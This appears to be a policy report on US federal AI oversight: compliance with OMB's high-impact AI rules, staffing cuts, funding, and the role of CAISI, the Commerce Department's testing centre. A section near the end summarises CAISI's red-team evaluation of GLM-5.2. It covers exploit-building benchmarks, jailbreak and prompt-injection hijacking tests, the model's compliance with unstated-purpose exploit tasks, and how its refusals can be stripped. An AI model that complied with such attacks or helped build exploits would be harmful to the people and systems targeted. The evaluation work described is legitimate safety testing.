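The rarity of waivers is weak evidence that agencies are complying, because there are much easier ways to avoid the requirements. An agency must give written reasons both for a waiver and for deciding that a listed use is not high-impact, but a waiver also requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB and yearly recertification. M-25-21 doesn't require written reasons for deciding that a use outside the listed categories is not high-impact.

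### What the Brookings figures measure

Brookings compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories to see whether agencies had reclassified their AI uses. Among the uses it could match by agency and name, 175 kept their high-risk label (about 85% of those that had it in 2024) and 32 lost it. Eight gained the label, including uses in health-care billing and diagnosis.

This suggests that agencies didn't relabel risky uses wholesale between the two years. But the comparison covers only part of the list, because 144 of the 351 risky uses in the 2024 inventory have no match. Agencies might have retired, withheld or renamed those. The comparison also doesn't include changes agencies made after OMB collected its 2025 data, such as Homeland Security's in July.

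Nine of the 32 downgrades were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. At least one used machine learning to sort threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. That is doubtful for a sorting tool if agents read reports in the order it suggests, since a dangerous report near the bottom could wait for days. The new memorandum can't fully explain such narrow readings, because the Biden-era definition used the same test and Just Security was already criticising Homeland Security for interpreting it narrowly.

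Brookings also found that agencies had left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. That is a serious reporting failure, but it doesn't show that the safeguards themselves were missing, because an agency that tested a tool and left the field blank looks the same as one that never tested. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden-era rules, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published much more about its safeguards in 2024. She thought it might still be taking the same care without disclosing it, though the omission gave her "a lot less confidence".

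The data were also out of date for the largest agency. AI Analytics counts only 45 high-impact uses government-wide with completed pre-deployment testing in OMB's file, but Veterans Affairs alone says it has complied for 90. Unless the department answered "in progress" for at least half of those uses, the file doesn't include its April answers. AI Analytics was still using that file in August.

AI Analytics' table counts uses rather than agencies, so it doesn't support its claim that "roughly seven in ten agencies have said nothing at all" about each safeguard. Agencies also didn't have to answer for many of those uses, because they weren't fully deployed. The answers they did give are more revealing than the blanks. Of the 128 entries with an answer on appeals, only 16 have an established process, 78 have one in progress, and 34 are marked not applicable. Some of the 78 may not be in operation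 yet, but an agency that reported "in progress" for a deployed use after 3 April would be admitting that it had missed the deadline.

A "yes" is not proof either, because each agency answers for its own tools. Someone has to check the test results and the appeals to learn whether a safeguard works.

### What the inspectors general found

The Small Business Administration (SBA) was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses by April. In an advisory made public on 28 September 2026, its inspector general credited the SBA with "initial steps" but found that it had no process for identifying such uses and had never convened its AI governance board, which M-25-21 required it to do by July 2025. Bracken reports that the agency had not finished its AI strategy or written a generative AI policy.

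The inspector general's main example was the SBA's unlisted Palantir pilot, which looks for fraud in pandemic loans. SBA managers said that the pilot didn't qualify as high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list supports the inspector general because it includes both loans and the detection of fraudulent use of government services. If an investigator opens a case because the model flagged a loan, the flag is a principal basis for that action, whoever later decides about charges. This answers what would be the managers' best argument, that a person decides what to do about each flagged loan.

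The SBA could have tried to rely on the exemption for pilots instead. But that exemption requires the chief AI officer's certification and covers only pilots of limited scale, and in July the agency announced that it was expanding its work with Palantir.

The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector general will close the recommendations only when the agency provides evidence of the changes. The problem dates back to at least 2021. By then, according to FedScoop, the SBA had deployed a machine-learning tool against pandemic loan fraud, but it published no inventory of its AI uses until 2026, after it had dropped the tool.

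The inspector general for tax administration found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which has far more experience with such models, kept inconsistent records of data-quality checks for high-impact AI (FedScoop, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, 2026). *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS has hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some. The whole Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, listed 129 uses in the 2025 inventory, four of them high-impact, so the IRS has either added many uses since then or counts them differently. The number of high-impact uses could rise once the IRS has assessed the rest.

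### Hiring tools and OMB's list

While inspectors general were finding too few high-impact labels, OPM was telling agencies that they used the label too readily in hiring. Its August 2026 memorandum names four groups of uses that OPM considers "generally not high-impact": drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a final offer, and analysing completed hiring. OMB presumes AI to be high-impact when it is a principal basis for determining the terms or conditions of federal employment, and its list includes "pre-employment screening" and "hiring".

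Analysis of completed hiring is the easiest of these to accept, because no applicant's job depends on it. File checks are fine too if, as OPM requires, an official verifies any flag that could lose an applicant the offer. Drafting is a little more complicated because, although the wording of an advertisement matters little, the same group includes "crediting plans", which set how many points each qualification earns and so affect every applicant's score. OPM sensibly requires the agency either to validate the draft against the actual duties of the job or to treat the use as high-impact.

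OPM's argument is weakest on evaluating applicants. OPM accepts that OMB presumes screening and scoring to be high-impact, but argues that agencies can typically rebut the presumption. To do so for scoring, an official must review the whole application package, be able to trace each score to the crediting plan and the applicant's answers, and certify the result.

Suppose 300 people apply, the AI scores them all, and an official sends the top 15 to the hiring manager after confirming that the scores follow the plan. The official has checked the AI's work, but the AI's ranking still determined who went forward. Reading all 300 applications would leave the official with little time saved by using the AI, so officials have a strong temptation to certify the scores without doing that reading.

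OPM reasons that the official's judgement "rather than the AI output" justifies the decision, but a decision can have more than one principal basis. A tool that only finds the relevant page of a résumé might not be a principal basis, but it is hard to say that of a ranking that eliminates 285 people. OPM acknowledges that its views aren't official OMB determinations.

Applicants keep some protection even when the AI isn't labeled high-impact. Agencies must still verify, before deployment and periodically afterward, that the AI applies veterans' preference correctly, that people with disabilities can use the process, and that applicants can ask for reconsideration if the agency finds them ineligible. But agencies don't have to complete an impact assessment with an independent review, where someone outside the project would be most likely to question the ranking.

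### Who enforces the deadline

OMB has the most direct authority. It can demand an agency's documentation at any time or in periodic "accountability reviews", and it sets the inventory's questions. It has published the agencies' answers, including those left blank, but no results from the reviews. There is no public sign that it has ordered an agency to switch off a system.

Inspectors general can examine internal records and interview managers, which is how one found that SBA managers didn't consider the Palantir pilot high-impact. Inspectors general and GAO can recommend changes but can't shut anything down. In May 2026 GAO recommended that the SBA establish procedures for inventory reporting. In October it reported problems with collaboration and staffing in the Defense Department's oversight of responsible AI. The department had reported 378 AI uses internally as of February but doesn't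 have to publish an inventory. GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations, which the department hadn't acted on.

Congress could turn the minimum practices into law, which would protect them from a change of administration. So far its response to the SBA's failures has been narrower. In May the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill that would require the agency to report on its AI use every year.

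Courts have the least basis for enforcing M-25-21, because OMB wrote it to govern agencies without creating rights for the public. OMB did prepare for litigation, asking in a footnote that the other provisions stay in force if a court blocks one. No court appears to have ordered an agency to apply the minimum practices.

Some systems stopped running around the deadline or in the months after it, but agencies have published little about why. Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, but didn't name any to FedScoop. Veterans Affairs is probably the clearest case, because the four uses it retired or moved back had been in operation. By July, Homeland Security had retired two high-impact ICE tools. One was the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The other was a résumé-screening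 tool that ICE had used only since January. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE as intended, in which case the agency might have dropped it even without the deadline.

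## Agency staff: hiring, cuts and reliance on contractors

Most of what M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI needs skilled staff, who must design tests, question vendors and notice when caseworkers have stopped reading the files. In early 2024, while agencies were rushing to hire AI specialists, the White House's AI and Tech Talent Task Force ran a pulse survey of federal employees. About half of respondents did not believe their organisation had the right staff to build, manage or buy AI. In 2025 the government lost thousands of technology workers.

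### Job listings that mention AI

Federal personnel data sort staff by occupation, but people who work on AI are spread over several occupations, so Brookings looked at job advertisements. It collected more than 165,000 listings that agencies had posted on USAJobs, the government's hiring site, between January 2016 and 10 March 2026. The listings came from seven occupations where AI specialists are likely to work, such as data science, statistics and IT management. Brookings filtered out non-technical jobs and ordinary IT support using keywords that a language model drafted and the researcher revised. That left just over 56,000 technical listings, of which about 1,600 (just under 3%) explicitly mentioned AI.

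US government agencies posted no listings for AI jobs in 2016, 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024, when these made up about 8% of technical listings. From the start of 2025 to the end of the data, agencies posted 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. That is about 11 a month, compared with 26 a month in 2024, though the 2024 figure may include some part-time roles.

AI jobs don't seem to have fared worse than other federal jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) found that new federal hires fell 56%, from 263,433 in 2024 to 116,912 in 2025. The monthly rate of AI job listings fell by about 58%.

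Listings don't show how many people were hired, because one announcement can fill dozens of posts or none. The keyword search would also miss AI jobs whose advertisements never mention AI. Brookings found some of these among recent postings meant to speed up AI adoption, and it suspects that they deter qualified people who don't realise the jobs involve AI.

Pay is a smaller obstacle than many people assume. Of the nearly 35,000 technical job listings with an identifiable pay scale, 60% were at grade GS-12 or above, where salaries start at around $100,000. Technologists whom Brookings interviewed complained more about promotion than about pay. Senior technical posts are scarce, so people move to a similar job at another agency or leave for a private company.

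### The hiring surge

Biden tried to fix the shortage with a "National AI Talent Surge", launched in October 2023 under Executive Order 14110. OPM let agencies appoint AI specialists without the usual rating and ranking of candidates, and hire temporary staff for up to four years.

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reported at least 172 hires by the end of March 2024. Agencies planned to add more than 500 by September 2025, and said that meeting current needs alone would take over 350 more people. These self-reported figures include "AI-enabling" staff such as lawyers, recruiters and programme managers, so not everyone counted could test a model. The task force left the Defense Department out of the total. The department planned to hire over 9,000 people, so it must have been using a far broader definition.

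The hiring surge had brought in around 250 people by October 2024, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI. That was a respectable result for a year's work, but small relative to a workforce of 2.3 million.

### The 2025 cuts

Trump took office in January 2025 and began to shrink the federal workforce. By December it had about 238,000 fewer people than a year earlier, according to Pew. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) found that 19,519 technology, data and telecommunications staff left between the inauguration and the end of the year. After new hires, the net loss was 17,228.

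Agencies laid off only about 450 of these workers. MeriTalk reports that 8,910 people in IT and telecommunications jobs alone took the administration's deferred resignation offer, under which they agreed to quit but stayed on the payroll for some months. Many others retired or resigned. The administration emphasises how few people it laid off, but many of those who left say they did so because managers had threatened them with layoffs or because the workplace had become toxic.

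The departures slowed the modernisation of tax systems at the IRS and stalled the overhaul of a system that tracks diseases such as tuberculosis. Greg Barbaccia, by then the administration's chief information officer, conceded there had been "quite a bit of disruption" but said he hadn't seen major system failures across the government.

Recent hires were the easiest to dismiss because new federal employees start on probation, which usually lasts one or two years, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026). Before 2025, an agency dismissing someone on probation had to consider whether their performance or conduct was unsatisfactory. An executive order of April 2025 lets it also consider whether keeping the person would advance its goals. To keep someone, the agency now has to certify in the last 30 days of probation that they should stay. Agencies can dismiss people on probation without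 notice or severance, and most of those dismissed can't appeal, according to the public radio station WFAE (2025).

An AI specialist who joined in mid-2024 was therefore still on probation when the mass dismissals began in February 2025, and had much less protection than a colleague with ten years' service. According to Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, DOGE dismissed hundreds of recent technology hires who were on probation or fixed terms. It also took over the US Digital Service, a White House technology team that had helped to recruit for the surge. In March 2025 GSA closed 18F, its in-house digital services team.

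Still, across 11 agencies with health or safety missions, probationary employees were only somewhat more likely to leave than staff as a whole. GAO found that 19% of them left during 2025, compared with 15% of all employees. At the Agriculture Department the rates were 42% and 30%, but at Interior probationary employees were less likely to leave than average. Nearly four fifths of the probationary employees' departures were recorded as voluntary, almost the same share as for all staff.

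No agency appears to have published a count of how many of the surge's recruits left. Angelica Quirarte, who helped to hire about 250 AI experts and resigned 23 days into the new administration, told Bennett she thought about 10% of them were still in government in April 2025. That would mean about 225 departures in three months. If the recruits had left at the average rate GAO found for probationers, fewer than 50 would have gone in the whole year. The real number is probably well above 50, because DOGE targeted teams where many of them worked, but the figure of 225 rests on one recruiter's estimate.

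### The US Tech Force

In December 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, a programme that aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year. OPM finds and tests the candidates, while agencies hire and pay them and choose their projects. About 40 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, have agreed to help train the recruits and to lend managers, who take leave from their jobs. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that the Justice Department approved a plan to let those managers keep their deferred pay, such as company shares they will receive later.

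The terms are very different from those of the US Digital Corps, an older programme for people early in their careers:

| | US Digital Corps | US Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 2021 | December 2025 |
| Length | Two years | Up to two years |
| Starting grade | GS-9 | GS-14 |
| Pay | $86,000 to start, in Washington | $150,000 to $200,000 |
| Afterwards | Permanent federal job | No expectation of staying |
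| Size | 70 in the 2024 cohort | About 500 by November 2026 |

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, had hoped to fill the first cohort as early as March 2026. Only ten people had started by May and about 60 by June. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that the number had reached "just about 500" by 17 November, half the target of 1,000. Kupor said the programme was "going really well", and OPM still expects to meet the target. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, pointed to slow onboarding. Agency personnel offices were also unsure which hiring rules applied, and weren't used to picking people from a central list.

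Five hundred recruits equal about 3% of the government's net loss of technology staff in 2025. That figure slightly understates what they could contribute, because many of those who left ran ordinary IT systems and a few good engineers can have a disproportionate effect.

The case for fixed terms is that they attract people who would never commit to a government career. An engineer can spend two years on a large public problem, at a salary fairly close to a company's, then return to industry with that experience. These recruits also bring up-to-date skills, which matters in a field that changes this quickly. LawAI sees major benefits in a programme on this scale, though it warned early on that security clearances and the lack of dedicated funding would slow it.

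The main objection is that fellows take their knowledge with them when they leave. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) adds that career staff who dislike a project can wait for the fellows to go. The pay may also cause resentment. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lack the experience normal for a GS-14, and some of their new colleagues will have spent many years reaching that grade. Managers on loan from companies that sell to the government, who are still due shares in those companies, have an obvious conflict of interest, even if ethics officials review each case.

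Fixed terms look better suited to building AI tools than to overseeing them. A fellow can write a useful program in two years, but M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor a high-impact tool for as long as it is in use, and the person who retests it in 2029 should ideally know why it failed in 2027. LawAI also noted that the Tech Force's list of project types covers AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services, but not evaluating or monitoring AI.

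Two proposals could help agencies keep more of the fellows. LawAI suggests an executive order that would let them move into permanent posts without competing against outside applicants, as Peace Corps volunteers can. A House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs, according to *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026). OPM is also pushing agencies to recruit more young people directly. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a government-wide goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers.

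### Who builds the systems

Agencies rely on contractors because they have too few specialists of their own. In the 2025 inventory, just over 1,600 of the 3,611 entries record who developed the AI. Brookings found that, of these, contractors had developed 72% of the uses in full operation, alone or with agency staff, and agencies had built the other 28% themselves. The split was roughly even among uses that agencies had not yet deployed.

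Brookings offers two possible explanations for that gap. Agencies may have become more capable, so they build more of their newer projects in-house, while the deployed projects date from when they relied more on vendors. Or agencies may be able to build prototypes but not turn them into reliable services, so their in-house projects stall while contractors' projects are deployed.

The first reading is hard to reconcile with a year in which the government lost so many technologists, although some of the projects could predate the cuts. The second fits better, but the pattern could also arise because building software takes longer than buying it. An agency may deploy a finished product within weeks but spend a year developing its own. In-house work would then make up more of the unfinished projects even if every one of them eventually succeeded. Settling the question would require tracking individual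 projects from year to year, which is difficult because of the inventory's missing identifiers. More than half of the entries also don't record a developer, so the true share could be well above or below 72%.

Under either interpretation, agencies need their own specialists. Good contract terms give an agency the right to test a vendor's system, but a contractor can't credibly be the only judge of its own work.

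### "Untenable" oversight at the Agriculture Department

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, spoke at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas said the department no longer had the staff or contract support to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks what the AI does as it works. "I think that's untenable in our industry or in government," he said, and added that AI tools should instead do the work "and then report back to us."

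The shortage is real. GAO's figures show the department shrinking from 91,047 employees to 72,049 in 2025, a loss of 21%.

Rojas wants AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to have minimal privileges. He would let them run without a person involved only if the agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks, keeps a protected zone between those networks and the outside, and monitors them continuously. He is an IT security official who was speaking on a panel, not announcing department policy. His approach is sensible for many IT security tasks, such as sorting thousands of network alerts, and M-25-21 allows it for them because the memo's minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses.

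The same approach would be harder to justify if the department used it for farm loans. M-25-21's oversight requirement has no exemption for agencies that are short of staff, though the chief AI officer could try to argue for a waiver. Rojas's safeguards also address a different danger. Minimal privileges stop an agent from reaching data it shouldn't see, but they don't show whether it has misread a farmer's income.

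Suppose a loan office receives 6,000 applications a month. An AI tool recommends a decision on each, and 20 reviewers each have 100 hours a month to check the recommendations, or 20 minutes per application. The office then loses four reviewers, about the same proportion as the whole department lost. The remaining 16 can either spend 16 minutes on each application or keep to 20 minutes and leave 1,200 a month unchecked.

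If staff start approving recommendations without reading them, a use that the office could previously have argued was not high-impact becomes high-impact, as with the housing tool. It then needs all seven minimum practices. Staff cuts can therefore increase the oversight the rules require while leaving fewer people to do it.

Another official at the conference, Customs and Border Protection adviser Ajay Phogat, disagreed with Rojas. He wanted to keep humans in the loop and compared AI to a gun in the hands of a child, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences."

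### The budget cycle and the Technology Modernization Fund

An agency that knows which people and tools it needs must still request the money long in advance. Budget planning starts about a year and a half before the fiscal year, which begins on 1 October. An agency began planning its 2028 budget around April 2026 and may still be spending that money in September 2028. Brookings points out that a pilot can be obsolete before it reaches full scale. The Tech Force creates a smaller version of the same problem, because agencies have to pay its fellows from their own budgets. Ten fellows cost at least $1.5 million a year in unbudgeted salaries.

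The Technology Modernization Fund is meant to get round this. Congress created it in 2017, and GSA and OMB run it. An agency can propose a project at any time of year, instead of waiting for the next budget. A board picks the best proposals, the fund advances the money, and the agency repays it from savings or later appropriations. In principle the repayments then finance other projects, which is why Posilkin (2026), in *Congress reauthorized the Technology Modernization Fund through the fiscal year*, calls it a "revolving fund". (Posilkin is the fund's acting director and was arguing for its renewal.)

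GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that the board had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 unclassified projects by the end of fiscal 2025. It found small savings so far, with substantial ones expected later. AI has been a minor part of this investment. After a 2024 call for AI proposals, the fund supported $51 million of AI-related projects, including $18.2 million for the State Department to use generative AI in diplomacy and a smaller award to CAISI.

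The Biden administration had relaxed the repayment terms for the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), but the Trump administration requires full repayment in most cases, according to Briefly's news digest *Funding bill extends TMF and cyber measures through September*. Suppose a housing agency borrows $5 million for a tool that checks incomes and has to repay $1 million a year for five years. If the tool saves caseworkers 20,000 hours a year, the agency can process claims faster, but it has no extra money for repayments unless it cuts jobs or cancels a contract. Full repayment therefore favours AI that replaces people or vendors over AI that improves decisions. Brookings also reports complaints about the paperwork and thinks uncertainty over repayment may deter agencies from applying.

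The fund is also less dependable than its purpose requires. Its authorization lapsed in December 2025, which stopped new investments until Congress extended it in early 2026, and then only to 30 September. *TMF Seeks Proposals for Federal AI, Permitting Modernization Projects* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the fund asked for AI proposals in July with a deadline of the 24th, so agencies that needed more than a few weeks to prepare a proposal missed that round. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026), published on 2 October, reports four awards worth $83 million at the departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation, for work that includes AI agents and faster permits.

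### Whether AI can ease the shortage

Rojas's remark implies, more hopefully, that agencies need fewer people if AI can do much of the work. The best evidence for this so far is modest. Gray Barrett, who runs AI workforce programmes at the State Department, estimates that its chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average. Will doesn't report how Barrett arrived at that figure, and Barrett's job is to encourage people to use AI.

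Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week. If that figure is right and every remaining employee at the Agriculture Department saved as much, the department would gain the equivalent of about 3,600 full-time staff, compared with the 19,000 it lost in 2025. Agents that complete whole tasks could save far more time than a chatbot. An official at the National Institutes of Health told the same conference that AI lets researchers find out within days, rather than months, that an idea has failed.

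AI can also do part of the oversight. It can rerun a set of test cases after each update, compare the results with those of the previous version and pick out odd decisions for a person to read. That would help the loan office with its 1,200 unread applications. But specialists still have to decide what the right answers are and which errors the agency can accept, and agencies find these specialists hard to recruit.

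Adopting AI can add to staff's work in the short run. At the Library of Congress, which belongs to Congress and so isn't bound by OMB's rules, staff now propose more AI experiments than the digital strategy team can support. The Library has had to create a new role, "AI ops", to do the operational work those experiments need.

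## The US testing centre: its mandate and who directs it

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is an obvious place for agencies short of specialists to look for help. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But no statute sets out its duties, developers don't have to give it their models, and officials don't have to act on its findings.

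### CAISI's tasks

CAISI's instructions come from documents that the executive branch wrote and can rewrite. The Commerce Department set its current role in June 2025, when it dropped "Safety" from the name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as calling this a "continuation of the Institute's core mission". NIST now lists these tasks for the centre:

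- write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI, and help industry develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons
- compare American and foreign models, and track who is adopting the foreign ones
- look for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models
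- work on evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology

CAISI's task of defending American models against foreign regulators gives it a reason to keep quiet about faults it finds when testing them, though there is no public evidence that it has distorted a result.

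The White House added more specific instructions in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told CAISI to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results "as appropriate", which lets officials decide whether to publish them. The plan also assigned CAISI to produce guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves.

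### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps protect civilian networks) in charge. They had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for early government access to models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

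The order doesn't mention CAISI. The three bodies must consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. Formally, CAISI keeps its role, since it leads unclassified evaluations and the new process is classified. But both would measure the same skill in the same models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

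Developers who join the framework can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from this release, not from public release as news reports often say. Partners would normally get the model before the public does.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. This gives developers limited protection, because officials can still use other laws to block a release, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

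The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the framework could miss dangerous models. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order also gives the agencies new work that they must fund from existing appropriations.

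A White House official said the framework for evaluating AI models was finished by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Three days later, officials discussed it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. "We can't have secret, voluntary rules," wrote Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Transformer had reported that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, but outsiders can't check that without the text.

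### Testing by agreement

CAISI gets early access to American models through voluntary agreements. NIST made the first two in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

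CAISI can test AI models, but it can't delay a release or order a developer to fix a flaw. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, contrasts this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. If CAISI found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it could tell the developer and other agencies, but it would depend on them to act.

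### The evaluation of GLM-5.2

CAISI needs no agreement with the developer to test an open-weight model, and most of what the public knows about its methods comes from its reports on Chinese models of this kind. One such model is GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up, and it finished the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release.

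CAISI compared the model with others from China and the United States on nine tests of ability. The scores on seven of them, in per cent, were:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
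| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

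ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 steps it achieves, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

CAISI tested the American models' abilities with their outer safeguards, such as the filters that screen customers' requests, turned off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an ordinary customer couldn't have produced these scores. Testing of this kind is probably the clearest public benefit of CAISI's relations with developers.

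To combine the results into one scale, CAISI used item response theory, a method from the study of human exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are therefore e^(θ − δ). CAISI stretches the scale so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4, or a chance of about 71%. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 tests, some of them older. This lets it compare models that didn't all take the same tests, provided that one number fairly describes a model's ability.

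On that scale, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so it trailed the American frontier by at least six months. At hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release.

The mathematics test is too easy to separate these models, and GLM-5.2's lead over Opus 4.8 on it is within the margin of error. The two software tests are more informative. GLM-5.2 came within 6 points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public, but fell 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Training on the public problems could explain part of the difference between the two tests, but they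 also measure different skills, and GLM-5.2's gap to Opus 4.8 widened much less, from 12 points to 19.

CAISI then tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the best of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal). But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack but don't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

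GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. CAISI's automated system, which continually generates new attacks, needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than for the closed American models.

Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals entirely. CAISI didn't test a version without refusals, so it describes its misuse results as a lower bound. Removing refusals matters more for biology than for hacking, because the model was already complying with hacking requests.

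### Whether agencies use the results

A federal buyer could learn from this report, for example, that an assistant built on GLM-5.2 would be fairly hard to hijack. But there is little sign that agencies use CAISI's evaluations when choosing what to buy. OMB's purchasing rules rely on vendor documents and the buying agency's own tests, and no public rule appears to require a CAISI evaluation before an agency buys or deploys a model.

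CAISI's closest link to agencies' adoption of AI is an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs USAi, a platform where agencies can test and adopt generative AI. NIST announced the agreement on 18 March in *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). CAISI will help with methods for judging how models perform, how secure they are and how well they function in federal employees' real work. The two bodies also plan guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring it afterwards. GSA says CAISI will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks.

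CAISI gives agencies testing methods, but the agencies still have to do the testing. That suits a tool such as one for benefits, which an agency has to test on its own cases anyway. It makes less sense for security, because every agency that connects a model to its email faces the same hijacking risk, and CAISI could test each model for that once for all of them.

### April to June 2026

CAISI kept losing directors while it worked on these evaluations. In April the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which was then fighting the Defense Department in court. Chris Fall replaced him.

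In May the Commerce Department removed the description of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without giving a reason. The agreements may well have continued, since two people familiar with CAISI later told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

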